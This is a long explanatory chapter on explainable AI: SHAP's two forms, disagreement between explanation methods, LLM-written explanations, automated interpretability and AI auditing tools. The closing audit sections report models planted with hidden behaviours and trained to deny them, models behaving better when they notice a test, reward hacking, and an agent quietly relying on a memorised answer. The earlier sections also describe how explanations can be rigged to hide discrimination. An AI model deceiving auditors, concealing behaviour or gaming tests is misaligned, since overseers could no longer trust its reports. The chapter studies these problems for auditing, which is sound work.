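SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperated. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are available. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

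$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

The software adds the features one at a time, notes how much the prediction changes when feature $i$ is added, and averages this change over every possible order. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, so in practice it uses approximations or shortcuts. The user sees bars showing how the features move the prediction from the average risk, say 5%, to the patient's 12%.

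This is the only division that satisfies four conditions, which *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) sets out. For example, the values must add up to the whole payoff, and two equally informative features must get equal credit. These guarantees leave open how to calculate $v(S)$, since most models can't make a prediction with some of the features missing. There are two common solutions:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

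The *interventional* form fills in the missing features with values from other patients, even if those values don't fit the known features. The *conditional* form averages only over values that do fit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two forms are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

### A column and its exact copy

A small example shows how much they can differ. A model computes $10x_1$, and a second column, $x_2$, always equals $x_1$. Both columns equal 1 for one person and average 0 across everyone. The model's prediction for that person is 10 and its average prediction is 0, so SHAP divides the difference of 10 points between the two columns.

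| Features available | Expected prediction, interventional | Expected prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ | 10 | 10 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The forms differ in the third row. The interventional form takes $x_1$ from other people, for whom it averages 0. The conditional form uses the fact that $x_1$ must be 1 if $x_2$ is 1. With two features there are two possible orders, so the interventional values are

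$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(10-0)+\tfrac12(10-0)=10,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(10-10)=0$$

and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(10-0)+\tfrac12(10-10)=5$$

Suppose that $x_2$ records a protected attribute such as ethnicity, and $x_1$ records whether a person lives in a neighbourhood that is home to all members of one ethnic group and nobody else. An auditor who sees an interventional value of zero for ethnicity may conclude that the model treats the groups alike. The formula never uses $x_2$, but every member of the group still gets a prediction of 10. The conditional values reveal the connection, but they could mislead the auditor into thinking that the model uses the ethnicity column.

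A developer could exploit this. A model that computes $10x_2$ makes the same prediction for every real person, but interventional SHAP gives ethnicity all 10 points. Switching the formula to $10x_1$ removes ethnicity from the explanation without changing any decision. Conditional SHAP has a similar weakness because someone has to choose which columns to include. If the tool explains only the columns that the model uses, neighbourhood gets all 10 points and ethnicity disappears. Kumar and colleagues warn that this can lead two fairness audits of the same model to different results.

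*Asymmetric Shapley values* proposes using knowledge of cause and effect to decide such cases. If ethnicity determines where people live, the software considers only the order in which ethnicity comes first, so ethnicity gets 10 points and neighbourhood gets none. Somebody has to supply that knowledge, and Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to it a significant limitation.

A copied column can also change the credit other features get. Suppose knowing only a patient's smoking status or only her blood pressure leaves the expected prediction unchanged, but knowing both raises it by 12 points. SHAP credits each feature with 6 points. If the table also records blood pressure in a second unit, the conditional form of SHAP gives smoking 8 points and each blood-pressure column 2, even though the model's predictions haven't changed.

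Users cannot tell from the name "SHAP" which form a tool has computed. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes TreeSHAP, a fast program for tree-based models, as interventional, but Kumar and colleagues list both an interventional and a conditional version of it. They also note that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose program, is defined conditionally but in practice computes something close to the interventional form.

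Using one form for everything would not solve the problem, because both have flaws. The conditional form requires knowing how all the features depend on each other, which software has to estimate. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that the conditional form is highly sensitive to sparse data. The interventional form, like permutation importance, runs the model on patients who could not exist.

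### Causes, advice and leaked columns

An attribution describes how a model reached its estimate, not what causes the outcome it predicts. Doctors prescribe blood thinners to patients with a high risk of stroke, so a model that predicts strokes may learn that patients who take them have more strokes. SHAP might then show that the drug raised a patient's estimate by three points. That could describe the model accurately, but a patient who stopped taking the drug because of it would increase her actual risk. According to Sarpong and Commey, attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and which are even more rarely true.

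An attribution also doesn't reliably show how to change the prediction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. Someone with $x=1$ gets a score of 2, the highest possible, and the average score is 0, so SHAP gives $x$ a value of $+2$. Any change to $x$ would lower this person's score, but they may take the positive value to mean that raising $x$ would help.

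A leaked column often looks like a good reason for a prediction. In the stroke table, SHAP would rank "referred to a rehabilitation clinic" highest, which correctly reflects how much the model relies on it. The physician knows that stroke patients often need rehabilitation, so she may take the ranking as a sign that the model has learned some medicine. The SHAP chart doesn't show that staff filled in the column after the stroke.

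Kumar and colleagues describe fieldwork by Samir Passi and Steven Jackson at a company where managers declared a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions. People who judge a model this way will accept a leaked column more readily than a legitimate but surprising one. The list of important features can still help someone who knows about leakage, because a column that far outweighs all the others is a reason to ask when staff filled it in.

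### Disagreement and deception

Many data scientists compare several explanation methods, but the methods often disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such explanations, and 21 had often seen this disagreement. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on *gradients*, which measure how the prediction responds to tiny changes in each input.

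One test used a neural network trained on criminal defendants' records that had only seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. The methods disagreed more on loan data with 20 features, and more still on news texts, where most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On images, however, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

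Krishna and colleagues asked people who worked with explanation methods how they resolved disagreements between the methods. In 86% of the answers, people either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had none. A physician who sees only one method's bar chart would not know that the methods disagreed.

Two explanations of the same prediction can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which is correct usually makes little sense, because each method defines importance through its own assumptions. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) gives the example of a relevant feature that can become irrelevant when the method compares the case with a different baseline. Users must know the assumptions for this defence to work, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist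 for reporting them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This spares users conflicting explanations, but explanations that agree can still be misleading.

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can deliberately make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble real ones. Slack's team built models that discriminated against a group on cases that looked real and used a harmless rule on those that looked artificial, so the explanations mostly described the harmless rule. There is no reason to expect this from the physician's own tool, but a hospital manager who buys a finished model can't rule it out by reading the vendor's explanations.

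For images, software often produces a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned, yet some kinds of saliency map barely changed. These maps mostly trace shapes in the image, so a map of a retinal photograph would look just as convincing if the network had learned nothing about disease. *BSED* (2023) cites this work as a reason to require explanation methods to satisfy formal conditions like those behind the Shapley value.

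These experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and cover particular methods and models, so their exact figures may not apply to current tools. The two forms of SHAP conflict because they are defined differently, so improving the prediction model will not remove the conflict. In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey still conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

### Explanations written by language models

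Few physicians want to read a table of SHAP values, so developers now use language models to turn it into prose. The result is easier to understand. In tests of *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, its texts scored 0.81 out of 1 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.56 for SHAP values alone. The texts mentioned features that accounted for 94% of the total attribution. These are the developers' own figures, and a text can mention a feature but describe it incorrectly.

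Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often such texts get the facts wrong. They trained models to predict bad loans, employees leaving, students failing and law students failing the bar exam, and picked 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each dataset. Five language models explained each prediction using the three largest SHAP values, the person's data and the averages for people with a favourable prediction. Another language model extracted the claims from each text for comparison with the SHAP values. The table shows the percentage of claims that were correct.

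| Language model | Feature's value | Direction of its effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Each text covers three features. If errors were independent, about 4% of the texts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 64% of those from GPT-4o mini would get at least one direction wrong. The real shares are lower if errors cluster in the same texts.

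Most of these errors sound reasonable. In 86% of the cases where the text was wrong about whether a feature had helped or hurt the person, it presented a helpful feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Language models also invented facts. Some told students who had never failed a class that their record showed past challenges, and GPT-4o mini told employees with outside job offers that they had received few offers.

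These errors affected some groups more than others. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the person's sex does not solve this, because the years of experience trigger the error. Some texts for students also listed poor health as a factor that had hurt their result, although the instructions specified that the prediction model had not used health.

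The test was harder than everyday use in one respect. To get enough unfavourable cases, Van den Bulck and colleagues counted a student as failing when the predicted risk was only 10%. In a third of the student cases, the language model therefore had to explain a predicted failure when all three main features pointed towards passing. Some of the language models are now old, and the researchers expect accuracy to keep improving. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to protect patient data would still face the higher error rates.

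Software can catch many of these errors. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 texts about five datasets. Of these texts, 31 contained an error, including 8 of the 20 about stroke predictions. They had deliberately chosen the worst of four batches, so these rates are higher than usual. A language model extracted each text's claims, a simple program compared them with the SHAP values, and the language model rewrote any text whose claims didn't match. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two rounds of this reduced the number of faulty texts from about 30 to 3.

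Asking another language model to make the texts flow better undid most of the gain and left 25 or more faulty texts. That model sometimes suggested reversing an effect to fit common sense. The checker also reported errors in correct texts. He and Martens did not look for errors it missed, though they cite an earlier test that found none.

The checker verifies each feature's value, direction and rank, but the generated explanation usually adds a reason, such as that long experience shows commitment. The checker cannot verify these reasons because SHAP values do not contain any. If a physician reads that an irregular heartbeat raised the risk "because it allows clots to form", the reason is medically true, but the sentence is not evidence that the model has learned it.

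Other systems, such as TalkToModel, which He and Martens mention, let users ask follow-up questions about an explanation. This could help the physician, but the attributions cannot answer some natural questions. For example, if the physician asks what the estimate would be with lower blood pressure, the system has to rerun the prediction model with the new value, because a language model could only guess from the SHAP values.

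### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can read directly. She reasoned that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes differ from the model, because an explanation that matched it everywhere would be the model itself. People can read a shallow decision tree directly, but it is often less accurate than an opaque model.

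The *explainable boosting machine* tries to close that gap. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe it as a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

$$g\big(\mathbb E[y]\big)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ turns a probability into log-odds. The software learns each curve $f_j$ with small boosted trees, cycling through the features one at a time, and can add terms for pairs of features. The physician can see from a graph of each curve how, for example, the risk rises with age.

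She can also check a prediction by hand. Suppose the baseline is $-2.94$, which corresponds to a 5% risk. An irregular heartbeat adds 0.90, the patient's age adds 0.35, and her normal blood pressure subtracts 0.30. The sum is $-1.99$, which gives

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.99}}\approx 12\%$$

These numbers are the model's actual calculation, so there is no question of whether they are faithful to it.

Nori and colleagues compared the method with four others on five datasets, all with default settings. On heart-disease data from 303 patients, it had an AUROC of 0.916, against 0.870 for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. On credit-card fraud, XGBoost scored slightly higher, 0.981 against 0.975. The method's developers ran this comparison in 2019, and pretrained models for tables have since overtaken boosted trees. The physician may therefore have to give up some accuracy, but she can train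 both kinds of model and measure the difference on her own patients' data.

Readable models still have some of the problems described in this section. If two columns are copies of each other, $10x_1$ and $5x_1+5x_2$ make the same predictions, and the curves depend on how training divided the effect between the columns. A model with 30 curves and many pairs takes patience to read, and the approach doesn't suit raw images. The curve for the rehabilitation column would clearly show that a referral raises the predicted risk, but it would look just as sensible as the SHAP bar did.

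### Automatic tests of faithfulness

If the physician keeps an opaque model, software can test some explanations of it. One test, "remove and retrain", deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains the model again and checks whether its accuracy falls. Krishna and colleagues object that people who need explanations often have no access to the model. A physician who built hers with AutoML would have access, but the test can give the wrong answer when columns contain overlapping information. If she deletes $x_1$, the new model will use its copy $x_2$ and lose no accuracy, so $x_1$ will look unimportant even though the original model depended on it entirely.

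Researchers can also build a model whose true feature importances they know and check whether an explanation method recovers them. This test has to be artificial, because nobody knows the true importances in a real opaque model. Adebayo's test, which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, can reveal that a saliency map ignores what the network has learned, but a map that changes when the weights do may still highlight the wrong pixels.

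Other checks are easier to pass. *NEURON* reports that its SHAP values add up to the prediction almost perfectly, but Shapley values do so by definition, whichever form of them the software computes. He and Martens built a checker that treats the SHAP values as correct and tests only whether the text matches them. A text that gave neighbourhood all 10 points and ethnicity none would get a perfect score if the SHAP values did the same.

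## Automated descriptions of what happens inside a neural network

SHAP and LIME don't describe what happens between a model's inputs and its output. Automated interpretability tries to do this for neural networks. The physician's stroke model is a neural network if she used a pretrained one such as TabPFN, and any language model that turns her SHAP values into prose is also a neural network. The examples below come from language models because the methods were developed mostly on them.

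### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that passes through its layers. A *neuron* is one of the units in a layer. A common kind takes a weighted sum of its incoming numbers $x$, with weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and outputs

$$a=\max(0,\ w\cdot x+b)$$

This output is called the neuron's *activation*. It has a separate value for every token, so researchers can see which words in a text the neuron responds to.

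Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as legal terms and cooking times, which makes them hard to describe. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate these. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's numbers $x$ as a combination of a few items from a very long list. In its basic form, it computes a list $f$ from $x$, rebuilds an approximation $\hat x$ from $f$, and learns to minimise

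$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. Researchers call each entry a *feature*. The word can also mean an input column such as age, but in the rest of this section it means an entry of $f$. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

A *circuit* is a group of components that together perform a particular task. Many of these components are *attention heads*, which copy information from one token to another. A circuit description explains what each component contributes, while a feature description usually covers only when the feature is active.

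### Describe, predict and score

A layer can have thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a procedure that leaves the work to language models:

1. Run a large collection of texts through the network and keep those that activate the neuron or feature most strongly.
2. Show some of them to a language model, with the activations, and ask it what they have in common.
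3. Give only the resulting description to a second language model, called the simulator, and have it predict the activation on every token of some other texts.
4. Compare the predictions with the true activations.

For example, the texts that activate one feature most strongly might all mention blood-pressure readings, and the first language model might write "medical measurements". Given that description and the sentence "Her reading was 150 over 90", the simulator would predict high activations on the numbers and low activations on the other words.

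The score is the correlation between true activations $a_t$ and predicted activations $\hat a_t$ over all tokens of all test texts:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the predictions match the neuron's activations perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recalculated it for 400 neurons from OpenAI's original release, which used GPT-4 as the simulator, and found an average of 0.160. A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the neuron has no simple description, or that the simulator is poor at predicting, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

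Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues later applied the procedure to millions of features and added two tests that ask simpler questions. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and a text, and says whether any part of the text fits. In *fuzzing*, some tokens carry marks, and the language model says whether the marked tokens fit. Half of the score comes from texts where the feature is active and half from texts where it isn't:

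$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\big(\text{share of active texts accepted}+\text{share of inactive texts rejected}\big)$$

Guessing gives 0.5.

### A description that is right 91% or 9% of the time

Suppose a test uses 50 texts that activate the blood-pressure feature and 50 that don't. The description "medical measurements" fits all 50 activating texts. It also fits 5 of the others because they mention a patient's temperature or weight. Of the 55 texts that fit the description, 50 activate the feature, so the description's precision is 91%. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95.

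In ordinary text the feature is much rarer. If it is active in 1% of texts, then 100 texts out of 10,000 activate it and 9,900 don't. At the same rates, the description fits all of the 100 and 990 of the 9,900, so its precision is

$$\frac{100}{100+990}\approx 9\%$$

The description is too broad, but this barely showed in the test because half of the texts activated the feature. Balanced accuracy would still be 0.95 on the 10,000 texts, because it weights activating and non-activating texts equally, however rare the feature is.

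Fifty inactive texts are also too few to measure how often the description wrongly matches. Five matches out of 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 22%, which puts precision between about 4% and 23%. To reach 91% precision in ordinary text, the description could match only about one inactive text in a thousand. Confirming such a low rate would take roughly 3,000 inactive texts with no matches.

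How much this matters depends on how someone uses the description. A person who sees that the feature is active and reads "medical measurements" gets a vague but correct idea of the text, but someone who uses the description to predict when the feature will be active is wrong ten times out of eleven.

The activating texts are a biased sample of what activates the feature. They usually come from the strongest activations, so a description that matches them perfectly doesn't show what the feature does when it is only weakly active. They also depend on which texts researchers searched. In a collection of hospital records, a feature for numbers of any kind could look like a feature for blood pressure.

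### High scores without the description

Chen's main finding is that a simple rule can score well on these tests without using the description. He studied fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their descriptions and test results. For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, a typical test had 20 activating texts and five others. The software had cut each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. It marked the tokens where the feature was active, which nearly always included the ninth. In the other texts, it marked tokens at fixed positions that almost never included the ninth.

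A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark is therefore nearly always right. Chen found similar shortcuts in other public data:

| Test data | Rule that ignores the description | Score of the rule | Score of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 features of GPT-2 small | Is the ninth token marked? | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, the same features | How many tokens are marked? | 0.969 | 0.838 |
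| Fuzzing, 12 features of Gemma 2 | How many tokens are marked? | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Is this one of the first five texts? | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first three rows are balanced accuracies and the last is a correlation. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the website's software and had to infer which version the site used. If the marks in the inactive texts were actually at random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. This uncertainty doesn't affect the rule that counts marks, because that rule doesn't depend on their positions.

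The simulation data has a different weakness. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating texts first, followed by others. A small example shows why knowing the right texts is enough to earn a score. Two texts have four tokens each. The true activations are 0, 0, 0 and 8 in the first text and zero throughout the second. A predictor that outputs 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second has no idea which token matters, but its correlation is

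$$r=\frac{4}{\sqrt{56}\times\sqrt{2}}\approx0.38$$

Chen also found data leakage in Delphi, a widely used program for producing and testing descriptions. Delphi uses the same random seed to draw the texts for writing a description and the texts for testing it, so 10 of the 50 test texts for every feature had already been shown to the language model that wrote the description.

None of this proves that the language models used the shortcuts. Each scorer received 16 fuzzing texts for which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and it rarely made the same mistake, though 16 texts is a small sample. The evidence on whether the models counted marks is mixed. GPT-4 couldn't have used the order of the texts, because it wasn't given that information.

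To test whether the shortcuts change the conclusions, Chen used a commercial model called Jev to score 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's texts and once on natural passages cut at random positions. Jev's average correlation fell from 0.478 to 0.331, with drops for 44 of the 49 features. The passages also differed in length and content, so the shortcuts may explain only part of the drop. The two rankings of the features were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how good a description is, but there is no proof that they rank the features incorrectly.

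A good control is to shuffle the descriptions so that the scorer gets one from another feature. On the natural passages, this reduced Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and an open 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.194 to 0.019. Both scores therefore clearly depended on the descriptions. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score that a rule can reach without the description.

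Shuffling shows that the scorer uses the description, but it doesn't show whether the feature matters to the network. To test that, researchers can repeat the procedure on an untrained network with random weights, much as Adebayo's team did with saliency maps. Chen cites a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues in which features from random networks also scored well. This is probably because even a random network responds differently to different words, so some of its features will be active on, say, numbers. "Active on numbers" would then be a correct description, but it wouldn't reveal anything the network had learned. Chen also cites 2023 work that found a description can predict a neuron's activations well and still fail to capture its effect on the model's output.

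### Agents that run their own experiments

In the standard procedure, researchers decide in advance what evidence the language model sees. An agent can gather more evidence itself. For example, if "medical measurements" looks too broad as a description of a feature, the agent can write a sentence about a patient's weight, run it through the network and check whether the feature responds.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent to analyze circuits, using Claude Opus 4.1. They chose six tasks with previously published circuits of 8 to 64 attention heads each. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", so some heads have to detect that John appears twice and others have to copy the remaining name.

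The agent received the list of components and studied them one at a time. It could see which tokens a head attends to and which word the network would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. It could also replace a component's output with the output from a different sentence and see how the prediction changed. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. When the agent had finished, Claude sorted the components into groups by function. Across three runs of every task, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component.

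For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same language model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one pass. GPT-5 then judged how well each system's descriptions matched the published ones. Both came reasonably close to the human experts' descriptions, and the agent had no consistent advantage over the single pass. The agent's experiments were often sensible, which a comparison of final descriptions doesn't measure. For example, it checked whether a head that seemed to track who gives something also worked in sentences about talking or writing.

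The researchers then found reasons to doubt the comparison. Claude had apparently memorised one of the answers. When asked about the circuit for the Mary and John task, it listed the attention heads by number and gave each one's published role without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and it usually avoided the published terms, so a reader could not have detected the memorisation from the descriptions alone. For another task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

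To find out how much the memory helped, the team mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, and then it fell sharply, so both systems needed the experiments. The steady accuracy below 70% is harder to interpret, because the systems may have relied on memory or recognised the pattern despite the noise.

The published answers were also not reliable enough to serve as an answer key. Earlier work had labeled one head in a small network called Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring against the published answers would therefore have penalized an agent for correctly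 questioning the label.

They propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the network's predictions. Each head has one part that determines where it looks and another that determines what it copies. The researchers swap each part separately and measure how far the predictions move, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

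$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{where}}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{what}}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

For each head, let $u$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $v$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

$$\frac{v-u}{\max(u,v)}$$

which is positive if the head is closer to its own group. The table gives the average scores for five of the six tasks.

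| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Which object is in which box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping and mostly worse than the experts. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the experts' groupings, so the test seems to measure something real. But it covers only the grouping, so a system could put the right heads together, describe them wrongly and still get a high score. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

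In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) are more optimistic about experimenting agents. Their system, InterpAgent, tests each description of a feature on 12 texts that should activate it and 12 similar texts that shouldn't, then revises the description. The standard procedure had described one feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French, which happened to appear in texts about those subjects.

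Their overall figures are less convincing than this example. They ranked each feature's original description against the revised ones on seven measures. A revised description came first about 64% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent could make up to four revisions, and if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. The agent sometimes stopped earlier, which lowers that figure, and the revisions may well be better, but these percentages don't establish that. The agent also used the same seven measures to decide what to revise.

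### Asking for an audit in plain language

InterpAgent accepts requests such as "find features selective for Spanish text", so its user doesn't need to know which of thousands of features to inspect. Other tools test how a language model behaves without examining the network's internals. They could let outsiders audit a model that only specialists could examine before, if the outsiders can tell a real finding from a false one.

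The best-known tool of this kind is Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025. The physician could not use it on her stroke model, which doesn't hold conversations, but she could use it on a chatbot her hospital plans to buy. She would write an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Play a tired doctor who insists on ten times the correct dose, and see whether the assistant gives in." One language model, the *auditor*, plays the doctor and simulates any files or software the scene requires. A second, the *judge*, scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception or *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

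According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), one experiment that had taken more than an afternoon to program took about 15 minutes to recreate this way. Users still had to supply specific scenarios because language models were poor at inventing realistic ones. The judge could also miss subtle misbehaviour and flag harmless behaviour, so Anthropic recommends reading a sample of the conversations to calibrate it. When the same judge scored the same conversations twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated some of OpenAI's models more leniently than the other judges did.

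A language model may also notice the test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes more realistic scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47%. But the changes also hid the temptations better, so some models overlooked them and never faced the choice that the test was about. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a third version in May 2026 and passed the project to a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Anthropic says an add-on to this version lets users test a model with the instructions and surrounding software that it has in real use. That would suit a hospital, which needs to know how its chatbot behaves in its own setting.

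Measuring how often an audit succeeds requires models with known faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another invented citations. The researchers also trained most versions to deny their behaviour when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

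The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, another language model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the suspect model continued them outside the chat format, where it concealed less. Adding summaries of Petri conversations lowered the chat-only rate to 30.9%, mostly because the agent followed up on what Petri had flagged and explored less on its own. Petri ran with its default instructions, which Sheshadri and colleagues say cover a fairly narrow set of situations, so better instructions might have helped.

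Tools that look inside the network were less useful on the whole, and features from sparse autoencoders added little. One exception was a version of the model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 audits by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see the features. Even a correct description may not lead the agent to the fault, however. For another version, which cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating.

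The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a model with an accidental fault would resemble.

These figures are detection rates, and figures for false alarms are harder to find. Every version in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent had to make ten guesses each time. It would presumably have made ten wrong guesses about a model with no planted behaviour, and even in a successful audit up to nine of the ten are wrong. One tool made false alarms worse by altering the model's internal activations to make it more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the success rate dropped to 22.3%.

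Results can also depend on settings that an outsider is unlikely to consider. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on programming tasks with two auditors and two target models, changing only the background material given to the auditor. They measured *reward hacking*, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. When the auditor could read the target's conversations from a related benchmark, the average score for one pair of models rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on Petri's ten-point scale. A summary of the benchmark, without any conversations, had most of the same effect. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the score for another pair from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither kind of material consistently affected scores for sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

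Slater and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges, whose agreement was moderate (0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect). They also had to replace their first choice of judge because it often refused to score, and one auditor refused many of the tests for harmful compliance. A newcomer who ran into either refusal might read the missing results as a sign that nothing was wrong.

A physician can't tell from a sycophancy score of 3 whether her hospital's chatbot is safe. Anthropic says the scores are meaningful mainly when compared with each other, because they depend on which scenarios someone chose. She could compare two chatbots using the same scenarios, auditor and judges, but a different setup might reverse their ranking.

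The conversations are more useful to her than the scores because they are in plain language and she can see for herself whether the chatbot accepted a dangerous dose. She is probably better qualified to decide that than the judge or the engineer who runs the software. She cannot check the claim that a feature represents "medical measurements" this way.

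## Do users trust automatic explanations too much?

Users often trust automatic explanations too much. In most of the experiments below that measured people's decisions, explanations either made people more willing to accept a system's answers, including wrong ones, or did not help them notice its mistakes. Training in machine learning gives only limited protection. The clearest exceptions are explanations that let users quickly check the answer itself, which charts of SHAP values rarely do.

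### Measuring over-reliance

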